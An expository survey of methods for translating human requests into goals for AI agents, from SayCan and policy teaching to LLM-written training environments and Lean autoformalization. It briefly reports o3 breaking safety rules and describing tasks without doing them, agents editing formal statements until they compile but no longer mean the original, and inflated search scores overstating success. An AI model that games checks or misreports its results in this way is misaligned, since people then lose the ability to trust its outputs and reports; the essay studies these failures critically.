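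### Choosing among existing skills

If the agent already has a set of named skills, the translator can pick one. However, a language model may pick a skill that makes sense in general but is impossible at that moment. SayCan, the method described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), therefore multiplies the probability that the language model assigns to a skill's name as the next line of a plan by the skill's chance of success. The chance of success comes from reinforcement learning. If a skill earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount for delay, the expected reward from a given state is the probability of success.

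Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and there is no sponge in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If the chances of success are 0.1 and 0.8, the scores are

- pick up the sponge: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- find a sponge: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

The robot goes to look for a sponge, although the language model alone would have had it try to pick one up before any was in view. SayCan then adds the chosen step to the prompt and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" scores highest. Once the sponge is in view, picking it up is much more likely to succeed, so SayCan will probably choose that skill.

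Ahn and colleagues tested this on a real robot with 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, the robot chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and successfully carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, the share of instructions given a correct sequence in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings.

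The language model caused 65% of the errors and the success estimates caused the rest. The system often stopped too early on long tasks, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", though in some examples it helped to have the language model write out an explanation first.

Multiplying each skill's relevance by its chance of success only ranks the skills, and the top one may still be a poor choice. A skill that fits the request well but is very unlikely to succeed scores 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, which is lower than the 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 of an almost irrelevant skill that is likely to succeed. A translator using this rule would need a minimum score, and would tell the person it can't help if no skill reached it.

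Ahn and colleagues considered the range and quality of the skills the main bottleneck. When they added drawer skills, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only 33% of them. With a list of skills, the translator also can't specify a variation, such as a gentler grip, unless a skill has a setting for it.

By 2025, general-purpose models were writing the whole sequence of skills. In *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025), GPT-4o took images of the scene and returned pairs such as (microwave, place) and (handle, close). Another model then had to locate each object from its name, and part of that model was very sensitive to the wording. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025) used vision-language models to choose the skills and to check through a camera whether they were working. This monitoring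 addresses a weakness of SayCan, which could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high estimated chance of success.

In 2026, Lima and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to control robots, and one request shows what can go wrong without a separate success estimate. They had described in the prompt which objects were easy or hard to grasp, and the screwdriver was listed as harder than the power drill. When asked for "any tool I can use to screw with", o3 still chose the screwdriver because it was lighter. The planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. In SayCan, a low chance of success would have automatically reduced the screwdriver's score. Here, the grasping difficulty was only one sentence among many in the prompt, and o3 treated it as less important than the tool's weight.

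The system showed other signs of fragility. The robot sometimes put objects down without checking for free space. The o3 model sometimes explained how to do a task without attempting it, so the team added a second model to catch this. When an outdoor robot had to recharge and nobody had specified a level, it stopped at 80%, 90% or 100% on different runs. It also could not interrupt a skill, so if its battery ran low just after it set off, it would keep driving away from the charger until it reached its destination.

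The team repeated safety rules in several parts of the prompt, but o3 still broke them occasionally. They reported no success rates, so we can't tell how often any of this happened. But when the robot could not safely inspect a table while carrying a full box, it inspected the table first and then fetched the box. Moving the software to the outdoor robot, at least in simulation, took about a day.

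### Points in the agent's internal representation

Many agents already compress what they see into vectors. If the translator can find the vectors that correspond to a request, it can give them to the agent as its goal, without listing joint angles or writing a formula.

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will see after each action. The world model compresses each image into an internal state, predicts the next state, and can turn a state back into an image. The link to words comes from a vision-language model for video, which gives similar vectors to an eight-frame clip and a text that matches it.

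The researchers added two small networks, a connector and an aligner. The connector turns a clip's vector into the sequence of internal states that the agent would pass through. They trained it on unlabelled videos of the agent. A text's vector differs slightly from that of a matching clip, so the aligner moves it closer to where the clip's would be. They trained the aligner to remove noise they had added to clip vectors, which also needed no captions.

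A prompt such as a request to run thus becomes a short sequence of target states. The agent then practises inside the world model, with the reward

r = cos(agent's internal state, target internal state)

after a simple transformation of both. Timing needs some care, since an agent that starts on the ground takes longer than eight frames to get up and run. The method therefore slides the target sequence along the agent's movements and starts it where the two match best.

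On 14 tasks whose behaviour appeared in the training data, GenRL averaged 0.80 on a scale where 0 is random action and 1 is an expert. The best alternative scored 0.70. That method also combined a world model with the video model, but it translated the agent's states into the vision-language model's terms, whereas GenRL translated the prompt into the agent's terms. This difference therefore seems to account for much of the gap. GenRL scored about 1 on standing and walking with one simple body, but only 0.35 on making a stick figure run.

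Because the target is a sequence, it can express walking or running, which a single pose cannot. But eight frames are too short for a task with several stages, so Mazzaglia and colleagues suggest having a language model combine several learned behaviours in sequence. Targets for still poses also tended to move slightly, which they think explains why other methods did better on some kitchen tasks. The agent's experience is another limit, because a world model trained only on data of a body standing could support little beyond simple poses.

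GenRL's world model can turn the target back into images, which is its most useful feature for a translator. A user can see how the system has interpreted the prompt before training starts, and reword it if necessary. This check is less reliable for complex scenes, which the world model reconstructs poorly.

### From a sentence straight to a policy

Language can also determine a policy's weights. *TeNet* (Bighashdel and Luck, 2026) uses a language model once, to turn a task description into a vector. A second network, a hypernetwork, converts this vector into the roughly 40,000 weights of a small policy. The policy then runs without the language model and can choose more than 9,000 actions a second.

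Bighashdel and Luck trained the system to imitate expert demonstrations in simulation. Its policies succeeded 99% of the time on a set of 10 robot-arm tasks and 98% on a set of 50. A comparison method that identified each task from a short demonstration succeeded 73% and 61% of the time, but these rates rose to 99% and 97% when they also gave it a hypernetwork, which generates separate weights for each task. Most of the improvement therefore came from the hypernetwork. Using language meant that the user no longer had to provide a demonstration, and the policy was also far smaller and faster.

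The system had trained on these tasks. For new variants of a pick-and-place task, success rose from 80% with 50 training tasks to 99% with 1,600. The system also generalized better to new tasks when training had matched the description vectors to vectors of the demonstrated behaviour. *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) similarly reports that general-purpose language vectors alone did not specify a task well enough, so its system learned a representation of behaviour from demonstrations before matching it to text.

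Success still depended on the wording. When Bighashdel and Luck tested the set of 10 tasks with more complicated paraphrases, success fell from 99% to 89%, and to 82% with an older language model. A faithful translation, by definition, should produce the same behaviour when the instruction is paraphrased. This failure would also be hard to spot in advance, because there are only 40,000 weights to inspect, with no target pose or reward program. Someone would have to run the policy in a simulator and watch.

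In another test, the researchers requested running speeds for a simulated two-legged body. The policies closely matched new speeds within the trained range of up to 3 metres per second. When the researchers requested 3.5, the body ran at about 3, its physical limit. The policy's output doesn't indicate whether it reached the requested speed, so the translator has to measure the actual speed and compare it with the request.

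## Designing a situation in which the agent takes the wanted action

The heater controller has no input for a target temperature, so the translator had to influence it through its temperature reading. The same approach could in principle work for any agent without an input for a goal. The translator puts the agent in a situation where its usual behaviour is what the person wants.

In the simplest form of this problem, the policy is fixed. Call the policy π, the real state s and the goal action a*. The translator looks for a state s′ such that

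π(s′) = a*, with the distance d(s, s′) as small as possible

The distance should be small because an action that suits s′ is more likely to suit s if the two states are similar.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) used almost the same definition to explain agents that play Atari games. The method looked for the smallest change to the screen that would make an agent choose a specific different action. In Space Invaders, for example, removing one enemy changed an agent's choice from moving left and shooting to moving right.

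*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives one definition of the distance between two states. It describes each state by a few variables, adds up the differences in the numerical ones, such as a taxi's position, and adds 1 for each categorical variable that changes, such as the passenger's destination. Which state is nearest therefore depends on the variables the user chose.

### Three ways to change the situation

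The translator can change the agent's situation in three ways:

- It can change what the agent observes, while the world and the policy stay the same.
- It can change the real surroundings, or what the agent gains from its actions.
- It can retrain the agent in a new environment, which changes the policy itself.

Suppose the translator wants exactly 1 kW from the heater. Solving 0.5 × (20 − T) = 1 gives T = 18, so it sends a reading of 18. Any reading of 16 or below produces 2 kW, and 16 is the closest of these to the temperature of a warm room. No reading produces 3 kW, because 2 kW is the maximum.

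If the room is really at 21 degrees, the controller now heats a room that is already warm, and it never stops because the reading stays at 18. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the outside air is at 5 degrees and the room loses 0.05 kW for each degree it is warmer than that. With a constant 1 kW of heating, the room will settle at 25 degrees. If the translator instead subtracts 2 from each new reading, as in the earlier example, the room will settle at about 20.5. Both methods give the controller false readings, but T − 2 still rises and falls with the room's temperature.

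The translator could also cool the room itself to 18 degrees, for instance by having someone open a window. The controller would then have a correct reading and respond sensibly, but the person would be colder. Cheaper electricity would have no effect, because price does not appear in the controller's formula. It would matter only to a system that works out its actions from a reward function each time.

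Retraining is the slowest option. A developer would train a new controller in a simulator, with a reward centred on 22 degrees instead of 20. That controller would work without false readings or an open window.

### Policy teaching: changing what the agent gains

The theory behind the second approach, changing real incentives or surroundings, predates language models. Zhang and Parkes (2008) studied how someone can influence an agent they cannot command in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*. The agent could be a person as well as a machine, as when a teacher wants students to check their answers. Zhang, Chen and Parkes extended this to other agents and other kinds of change in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. For example, placing obstacles or changing the lighting can alter a robot's plans.

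In policy teaching, the designer adds a bonus Δ(s) to some states, and the agent then plans to maximize R(s) + Δ(s), where R(s) is its own reward. Bonuses can't be negative, and their expected total has a limit. If the designer knows R and has a particular policy in mind, they can find the bonuses with the smallest expected total that produce it by solving a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. The program requires the agent to prefer the wanted policy by a small margin ε, since an indifferent agent might choose something else.

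Usually the designer doesn't know the agent's reward function, R. The designer does know the possible states and actions, how actions change the state, and how the agent makes decisions, and can observe the agent's policy. Zhang and Parkes ruled out asking the agent about its preferences because they considered it intrusive and impractical. With a trained agent that has no language, asking would be impossible.

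The designer can still learn from what the agent does. Suppose the designer wants an agent to choose option B over option A, but doesn't know that the agent values A at 5 and B at 3.

| Bonus on B | Value of B to the agent | Choice | What the designer learns about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | A | A is worth at least as much as B |
| 1 | 4 | A | At least 1 |
| 2.5 | 5.5 | B | At most 2.5 |

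So the gap lies between 1 and 2.5 (it is actually 2). The agent now chooses B, so the designer can stop here. To save money, the designer could try a bonus of 1.75, which the agent would refuse, and the range would narrow to 1.75–2.5. Bonuses on B can't reveal the values 5 and 3 themselves, because an agent with values of 105 and 103 would make the same choices.

However, the size of the gap matters. In Zhang and Parkes's example, a five-dollar discount on a car will not persuade a buyer even if the seller has correctly worked out what the buyer likes.

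With many states, their method works in the same way:

1. Keep the set of all reward functions that are consistent with the agent's behaviour so far.
2. Pick one as a guess, and calculate bonuses that would produce the wanted policy if the guess were right.
3. Offer the bonuses and watch what the agent does.
4. Stop if it follows the wanted policy. Otherwise the guess was wrong, and the new behaviour rules out that reward function and others like it.

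The method reports failure if no remaining reward function would let the designer succeed within its budget. Zhang and Parkes proved that the method always ends, either by finding bonuses that work or by reporting that none will work by the required margin. A translator could pass this report on to the person.

They also proved a limit on the number of rounds. If the designer always guesses the centre of the remaining set, each wrong guess removes at least 1/e of the set's volume, or about 37%. The number of rounds is then at most

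|S| × log_b(R_max / δ), where b = 1 / (1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58 and δ = ε(1 − γ) / 2γ

Here |S| is the number of states, R_max is the largest reward the agent could have, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With 10 states, R_max = 4, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, the worst-case limit is about 164 rounds. In simulations of an advertising network with up to 100 states, a quicker rule for choosing guesses needed about 10 rounds on average.

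The available rewards may also be too small to induce the wanted policy. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), simulated parents offer a child limited rewards for coming home from school, but the child enjoys the park. The rewards were enough to get the child to come home after visiting the park, but rarely enough to get the child to come straight home. A translator in this position would have to tell the person that it achieved only part of the request.

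These results assume that the agent plans perfectly, keeps the same preferences and considers only the bonuses now on offer. An agent that looked ahead might turn down a bonus of 2.5 in the hope of being offered 4. According to Zhang and Parkes, a simple teaching rule still works if such an agent is patient enough. It works because the agent doesn't want the designer to stop making offers, as Zhang and colleagues explain for a related case. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to strategic agents and to designers who see only part of the agent's behaviour.

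For trained agents, the assumption about planning is probably the most restrictive. A neural network with fixed weights will not respond to a bonus, just as the heater controller does not respond to the price of electricity. The robot planner of Yu and colleagues would respond, because it recalculates its movements from whatever reward it has. If the policy is fixed, the designer has to change something the policy can observe or what happens after each action.

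The general framework of Zhang and colleagues allows such changes. It treats the agent as a known decision rule that takes the environment as an input and has unknown settings. If the list of possible settings is finite, each round either rules out at least one of them or finds an environment that meets the current target. But the designer must know the decision rule and predict exactly how each change will alter the environment. In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) consider a teacher who changes how the environment responds to a learning agent's actions. Their cost function weighs the size of the changes against how far the agent's behaviour is from the wanted policy.

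### Testing the proposal premise by premise

A translator that wants to get a goal action out of an existing agent in this way relies on four premises:

1. The translator can name the goal action.
2. Some state leads the agent to take it.
3. The translator can find that state.
4. The action still serves the person in the real situation.

The wanted action is easy to name when the agent is a heater. It is harder to name for a robot, whose actions are joint movements, and GPT-6 Astra did much worse on RoboDojo when it had to specify joint angles. In chess or mathematics, the whole difficulty is finding the right move or proof step. People also usually want a series of actions rather than a single action, so the translator may need a suitable state for each step.

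There may be no state that leads to the wanted action. The heater will never produce 3 kW, and a robot that has not learned to somersault will not do one in any situation. Some parts of the state may also not influence the policy. Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent with its own ship hidden from view, so a translator could not change this agent's choice by moving the ship on the screen.

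Finding a suitable state is straightforward if there are few enough states to search. Elashkin and Grumberg start from the real state, query the policy on every state one step away, and then move outwards. This guarantees that they find the smallest change that alters the action, without needing access to the policy's weights. They accept any different action, so a translator looking for a particular one would have to search further. The amount of computation grows with the number of states visited, and they stop the search early on large problems.

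Searching every possible screen of a video game is not feasible. Olson and colleagues instead start from the vector z₀ that represents the current screen inside a neural network, and look for a nearby vector z that minimizes

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a*))

where π(z, a*) is the probability that the agent takes the wanted action. The first term keeps z close to the starting point, and the second falls as that probability rises. Another network then turns the result into a picture.

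The pictures were informative about the agents' policies but not always realistic. Thirty people rated them 4.00 on average for realism on a six-point scale, compared with 4.97 for real screens. One picture from a submarine game showed two submarines, which never occurred in the training data. In a second study, participants had to work out which of two Space Invaders agents had the hidden ship. The share who answered correctly rose from 57% to 90% after they saw the pictures.

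As an alternative, the team searched 25 million recorded screens for the nearest one where the agent took a different action. These screens were real, but some were very different from the current one, and they didn't help participants identify the agent.

A state can be unsuitable even if the agent is very likely to take the wanted action in it. Olson and colleagues point out that this can happen with images that anyone would recognize as fake, and with images whose changes are too small to see. The same mathematics describes tampering, in which someone chooses an agent's inputs, incentives or training environment to produce behaviour its owner does not want.

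If the translator is to change the real surroundings, it must also be able to bring about the state it has found. Elashkin and Grumberg's states may be impossible to reach from the real state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RACCER, a method that addresses this by looking for a sequence of actions that leads to a state where the agent will probably take the wanted action.

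The last premise, that the action still serves the person, is the easiest to overlook because the search can succeed even when it is false. Elashkin and Grumberg trained a taxi agent that picks up the passenger only if the taxi is in the right place. Suppose the taxi is one square from an empty taxi stand, and the passenger is waiting at another stand. Moving the taxi one square and the passenger to the empty stand gives a state at a distance of only 2 in which the agent will choose to pick up. If the translator shows the agent this state, the agent takes the wanted action but nobody is there to pick up, so keeping the distance small does not ensure that the action serves the person.

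The T − 2 method avoids the problem because it has the same effect as raising the heater's target by 2. More generally, false inputs are safe if the right action for the false state is always the right action for the real state and the new goal. Goal-conditioned policies have an input for the goal, which the translator can set without falsifying any other input.

### When the translator does not know the right action

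Even if all four premises hold, the translator must know the right action before the search for a state can begin, because the search takes that action as an input. The agent then adds only the execution.

Designing a situation leaves the execution to the agent, which is most useful when the action is easy to describe but hard to carry out. For example, a walking robot needs thousands of coordinated motor commands to "walk to the door". If the translator has worked out that a heater should run at 1 kW, however, setting it directly would be simpler, provided there is a way to do so.

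When the translator can't solve a problem itself, the situation it designs has to pose the problem without assuming an answer. In a difficult chess position, this means giving the agent that position and the aim of winning, and for a proof-search program it means giving it the theorem to prove. If the translator instead searched for another position in which the agent plays a move the translator had already chosen, the agent would only be returning the translator's guess. The translator has to check that the problem matches what the person asked, but it doesn't need the solution.

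In Zhang and Parkes's value-based version of policy teaching, the designer has a score for each state and looks for the bonuses that lead to the highest total score, without choosing a policy in advance. Parents, for example, may want their child home without having a particular route in mind. This problem is much harder than producing a known policy. Zhang and Parkes proved that it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. On a desktop computer of the time, their program took about 20 seconds with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes with 20 states.

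Their method doesn't really escape the dilemma either. To choose the bonuses, the designer has to work out which policies it could produce and what each would achieve, so it does at least as much planning as the agent. This may be reasonable for parents, who still need the child to do the walking, but it would defeat the purpose of consulting a chess program, which people do to benefit from its planning.

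When results are easier to judge than to produce, a translator that can recognize success has a better option. It can try many situations and keep the ones that lead to success, without having to name the right action. Testing situations on a fixed agent takes little compute, but it can only draw out behavior the agent already has. Recent work mostly uses the third approach and retrains the agent in each new environment.

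### Language models that write environments

Designing training environments is an established field, usually called unsupervised environment design. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition. The environment has free parameters θ, such as the positions of walls. A teacher chooses θ, and a student trains to maximize its reward in the resulting environment. In *Learning to Design Games* (2018), the environment is a maze that changes to make the agent's reward as low as possible. The agent then learns to solve the new maze, and the cycle repeats.

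These methods can vary only what a person has chosen to make variable. A language model can instead write the whole environment as a program. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) were among the first to build a full training loop around this. One language model proposes a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another turns the description into code for the physical world, the reward function, the conditions for ending an attempt and a test of success. An agent then trains on the task. If the agent fails, a language model revises the program, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world.

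In one run with a simulated robot that had six possible actions, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6. The system used both the successes and the failures to choose later tasks. For example, after an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

The success test and the reward are separate programs because they have different purposes. A reward for "run forward" might encourage speed and regular leg movements, while the test only checks how far the robot got. The agent does not train on the test, so it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in it. But the same language model writes both programs, so if it misunderstands the task, both could be wrong. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the test's result only 72.7% of the time. The study used 2024 models, and current ones may well do better.

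OMNI-EPIC was built to produce an endless supply of tasks, and it can make a task easier after the agent fails. A translator that borrowed this method could use the easier tasks as practice, but it should still test the agent on the original request. If a person asked for a box to be moved to the far side of a platform, an agent that crosses without the box has not done what they wanted.

Later systems adapt environments to the agent more systematically. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent writes a batch of scenes, a second agent trains in them, and the coding agent uses the results to prepare the next batch. This worked better than training in fixed environments. In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both the environments and the policies, which evolve against each other in a zero-sum game.

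Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, come closer to what a translator needs, because their system starts from a given task. The system, called LIMEN, leaves the simulated world alone and designs the agent's interface to it. An interface is a pair (φ, R), where φ turns the simulator's full state into what the agent observes and R is the reward function. The aim is to find

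the φ and R that maximize F(π), where π is the policy the agent learns from φ and R

F is a measure of success at the task, such as how often the agent reaches its goal. The language model does not have to name any action. φ is a rule that applies to every state, so the agent's observations still change as the world changes, as they would with a reading of T − 2 but not with a constant reading of 18. The agent learns from scratch with these observations, so it can learn what they mean.

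Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, writes each interface as a pair of short programs. LIMEN trains agents on the interface, usually three with different random starting points, and records their average success. LIMEN then gives the model an earlier interface to modify, along with the best ones so far and recent failures with their error messages. To avoid repeating one design, it keeps the best interface for each combination of observation size and reward complexity. A full run tries 30 interfaces, takes one to seven hours of computation on graphics processors, and costs about $3 to $11 in language model fees.

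Jaswal and colleagues tested five tasks. In three grid-world tasks, the agent had to pick up an object, place one object next to another, or complete a series of steps across several rooms. The other two used simulated robots. An arm had to follow a moving point to within 2 cm on average, and a four-legged robot had to keep its balance and stay near its starting position while being pushed.

| Task | Average of 30 interfaces written without feedback | Best in LIMEN's search | Same interface, 10 new training runs |
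|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | not tested | 99% | 99% |
| Place objects together | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| Steps across rooms | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Follow a point (arm) | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |
| Keep balance (four legs) | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |

Feedback from training made a large difference. Comparing an average with a best result exaggerates the difference, but even the best of the 30 interfaces written without feedback fell far short of LIMEN's on every task where the team compared them. At least for this model, knowing the task was not enough to design a good situation in one attempt.

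The last column is the fairest estimate of how good the interfaces are, because the search picks the highest of 30 noisy scores, which was probably high partly by luck. When the team repeated the arm's training with the same budget, its success rate fell from 67% to 45%. Two of the grid-world agents' scores rose, possibly because those agents trained for longer the second time. A translator that reported the arm's search score to a person would have overstated how well the arm worked.

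The team also let LIMEN design only the observations or only the reward. When it designed only the reward, agents succeeded 1% of the time on the task across rooms, apparently because the standard observations did not show how objects were related. When it designed only the observations, the arm never succeeded, because a reward for complete success gave it too little to learn from. Every approach except designing both failed almost completely on at least one task.

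However, the arm did better when LIMEN designed only the reward (70%) than when it designed both the reward and the observations (45%). Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the observations had become too complicated. The model tended to include far more than necessary, such as 174 numbers for the simple task of picking up an object. They suggest penalizing large sets of observations, but have not tested this.

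Small changes to the reward could have a large effect. An early interface rewarded the four-legged robot for returning to its position only when it was upright. A later version dropped this condition, so the robot could also learn from recoveries in which it was still unsteady. This change and some new observations together raised success during the search from 32% to 55%.

The interfaces were also partly specific to the situation they were designed for. When the team doubled the force of the pushes and trained new four-legged agents with the same interface, the success rate fell from 50.3% to 17.8%. The arm's success rate fell only from 53.9% to 45.1% with a faster target, but it dropped to 29.9% when the target moved along a larger path.

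LIMEN does not guarantee that maximizing R will lead to success at the task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) requires that any optimal policy for the new reward also be optimal for the original one. This safeguard is stronger but needs an original reward that already expresses the task. LIMEN relies on its measure of success to reject bad rewards, and Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that the method would be much harder to use where no reliable measure exists. LIMEN also gives the observation programs full access to the simulator's state, such as exact positions that a real robot might have no sensor for.

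As with Eureka, a translator given a new request would need a source for such a measure. It could write one from the person's words, as OMNI-EPIC's language model did for each of its tasks, but a mistake in the measure would be hard to notice because the search would then find the situation that best produces the wrong result.

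## Formal statements that pass the checks and ask for the wrong thing

In robotics, it is often hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad translation or a weak agent. This is easier in mathematics, because once a theorem is written in a language that a computer can check, software can decide whether a proof of it is valid. If the proof is valid but doesn't answer the person's question, the mistake happened before the agent started.

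### A theorem as a starting state

Lean is a programming language for mathematics, in which a small program called the kernel checks every proof. A statement in Lean looks like this:

`theorem even_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n ^ 2) := by sorry`

The statement gives its name, then a natural number n, the hypothesis h that n is even, and the conclusion that n² is even. The word "sorry" stands in for the missing proof. Most statements also rely on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

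For a proof-search agent, this line is the starting state, made up of what the agent may assume and the goal it has to prove. Each action is a proof step, which Lean carries out, returning a new state or an error if the step isn't allowed. For example, if the agent writes n as k + k, the new goal is to show that (k + k)² is even. The agent succeeds when no goals remain. Translating a theorem into Lean is therefore a form of environment design that poses a problem without assuming its answer.

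Unlike a motor controller, this kind of agent already works with text, so it lacks only natural language. Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language.

Questions that ask for a value need more care. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, had language models translate exercises from an algebra textbook, one of which asked students to work out a number for each of twelve elements. GPT-5's translation included all the answers and left only the proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements that avoids this by leaving a separate blank for the answer. Lean can check that an answer leads to a valid proof but not that the answer is informative, so "the smallest n with this property" could pass as an answer to "What is the smallest n with this property?"

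### How AlphaProof learned from imperfect translations

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes AlphaProof. The system combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepMind had used for chess and Go. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes proof steps, and a search program explores where they lead.

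The agent needed far more formal problems than people had written. Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems into Lean (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). This produced about 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), an average of about 80 per problem.

Many of the translations could be wrong without doing much harm, because AlphaProof could usually still practise on a mistranslated problem. It tried to prove or disprove each statement, and any proof that Lean accepted was a correct example to learn from, even if the statement didn't match the original problem. Hubert and colleagues list a disproof rate of 50% among their training settings. They also give disproved statements a weight of zero, which presumably removed many bad translations from further practice.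 A translation that made a problem trivial would only waste some computation.

But a proof of a different theorem doesn't help a person who wants an answer to one particular question. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof then solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, and a second system solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was equivalent to a silver medal. This result is good evidence about the agent but no evidence about the automatic translator.

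### One theorem and two bad translations

A statement type-checks if every name in it refers to something that exists and every operation applies to the right kind of object. Lean would reject a statement about the square root of a triangle, for example. For statements without proofs, researchers use "compiles" to mean much the same thing. Lean can't check whether the statement is also faithful, because it has no access to the original wording.

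Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate the difference with the extreme value theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (Among the real numbers, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1.) They give three Lean versions, all of which type-check. In words, for a continuous function f on a compact set K:

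| Version | Statement | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in K | Yes |
| Hypothesis dropped | There is an x in K such that f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in K | No, because K may be empty |
| Quantifiers swapped | If K is not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(x) ≥ f(y) | Yes, trivially |

For f(x) = x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, the faithful version requires a single x that works for every y, and only x = 1/2 does. In the swapped version, x can depend on y, so we can choose x = y. That choice works for any function, so the proof has nothing to do with maxima.

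An agent given the second version could disprove it with the empty set, which would at least alert the person to a problem. Given the third version, the agent would quickly return a valid proof, and the person might believe it had proved the extreme value theorem.

The original sentence also omits the condition that K is non-empty, because mathematicians take it for granted, so a word-for-word translation would give the false version. The omitted condition is like an unstated constraint in a prompt.

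### How many compiled statements are faithful

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks. If a translation compiled, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each compared it with the original and graded it from 0 to 10. The researchers accepted it only if both grades were at least 9.

The best system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could look up definitions, request drafts from a specialized model and read Lean's error messages. It produced statements that compiled for 87.2% of the originals, but the researchers accepted its translations for only 57.7% of the originals. Three people who had not seen the models' verdicts then reviewed all 67 translations that had compiled but been rejected. A majority judged 54 wrong and the other 13 faithful. The agent had therefore written valid Lean with the wrong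 meaning for at least 23.8% of the originals.

The error messages contributed to this gap. With no tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and 45 of them passed the judges. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear may change the statement's meaning. When the agent had error messages, 82.9% of its translations passed if they took one or two steps, but only 11.5% if they took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps, but a translator could still ask for human review when a statement takes many attempts to compile.

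One of the confirmed errors was in the translation of a textbook statement that any nonempty set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so in Lean a set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity. The three reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2, which suggests that people who know Lean can also miss this kind of error.

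Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 1,966 algebra exercises. GPT-5 produced at least one statement that compiled for 44.1% of the exercises in one attempt each. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which used GPT-5 and could retry after errors, did so for 95.5%. However, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 51.2% of Codex's files faithful, not much more than the 45.1% from the single attempts. The team did not calibrate Opus against experts, so these figures are more useful for comparing systems than as estimates of accuracy. At least two people checked every statement for the 430 exercises the team has finished, and the checking took more work than the translation.

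### Errors of type and errors of meaning

In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) separated these two kinds of error on 186 undergraduate problems. The language model DeepSeek V4-Pro translated each problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 compared the result with a reference translation. If a translation didn't compile, Opus judged whether it would have the right meaning once repaired.

| Result | One attempt | Up to three retries with error messages |
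|---|---|---|
| Compiles, right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Does not compile, right meaning | 61 | 41 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Does not compile, wrong meaning | 14 | 4 |

Most of the initial failures were type errors, which are less dangerous than errors of meaning because Lean reports them. Retrying corrected 23 of the 61 translations that had only a type error. It also corrected 14 of the 16 that had compiled with the wrong meaning. The other 2 turned out to be mistakes in the reference translations, one of which added the same fraction every time instead of computing the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. After retrying, however, 8 other translations compiled with the wrong meaning, including 3 that had been correct on the first attempt.

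After the retries, 7% of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning, compared with at least 27% for the agent that Zhang and colleagues tested. The two teams used different models, problems and judging methods, so it's hard to say why the rates differ. The model matters, because the gap between compiled and accepted statements shrank from 29.5 to 11.0 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues ran their agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

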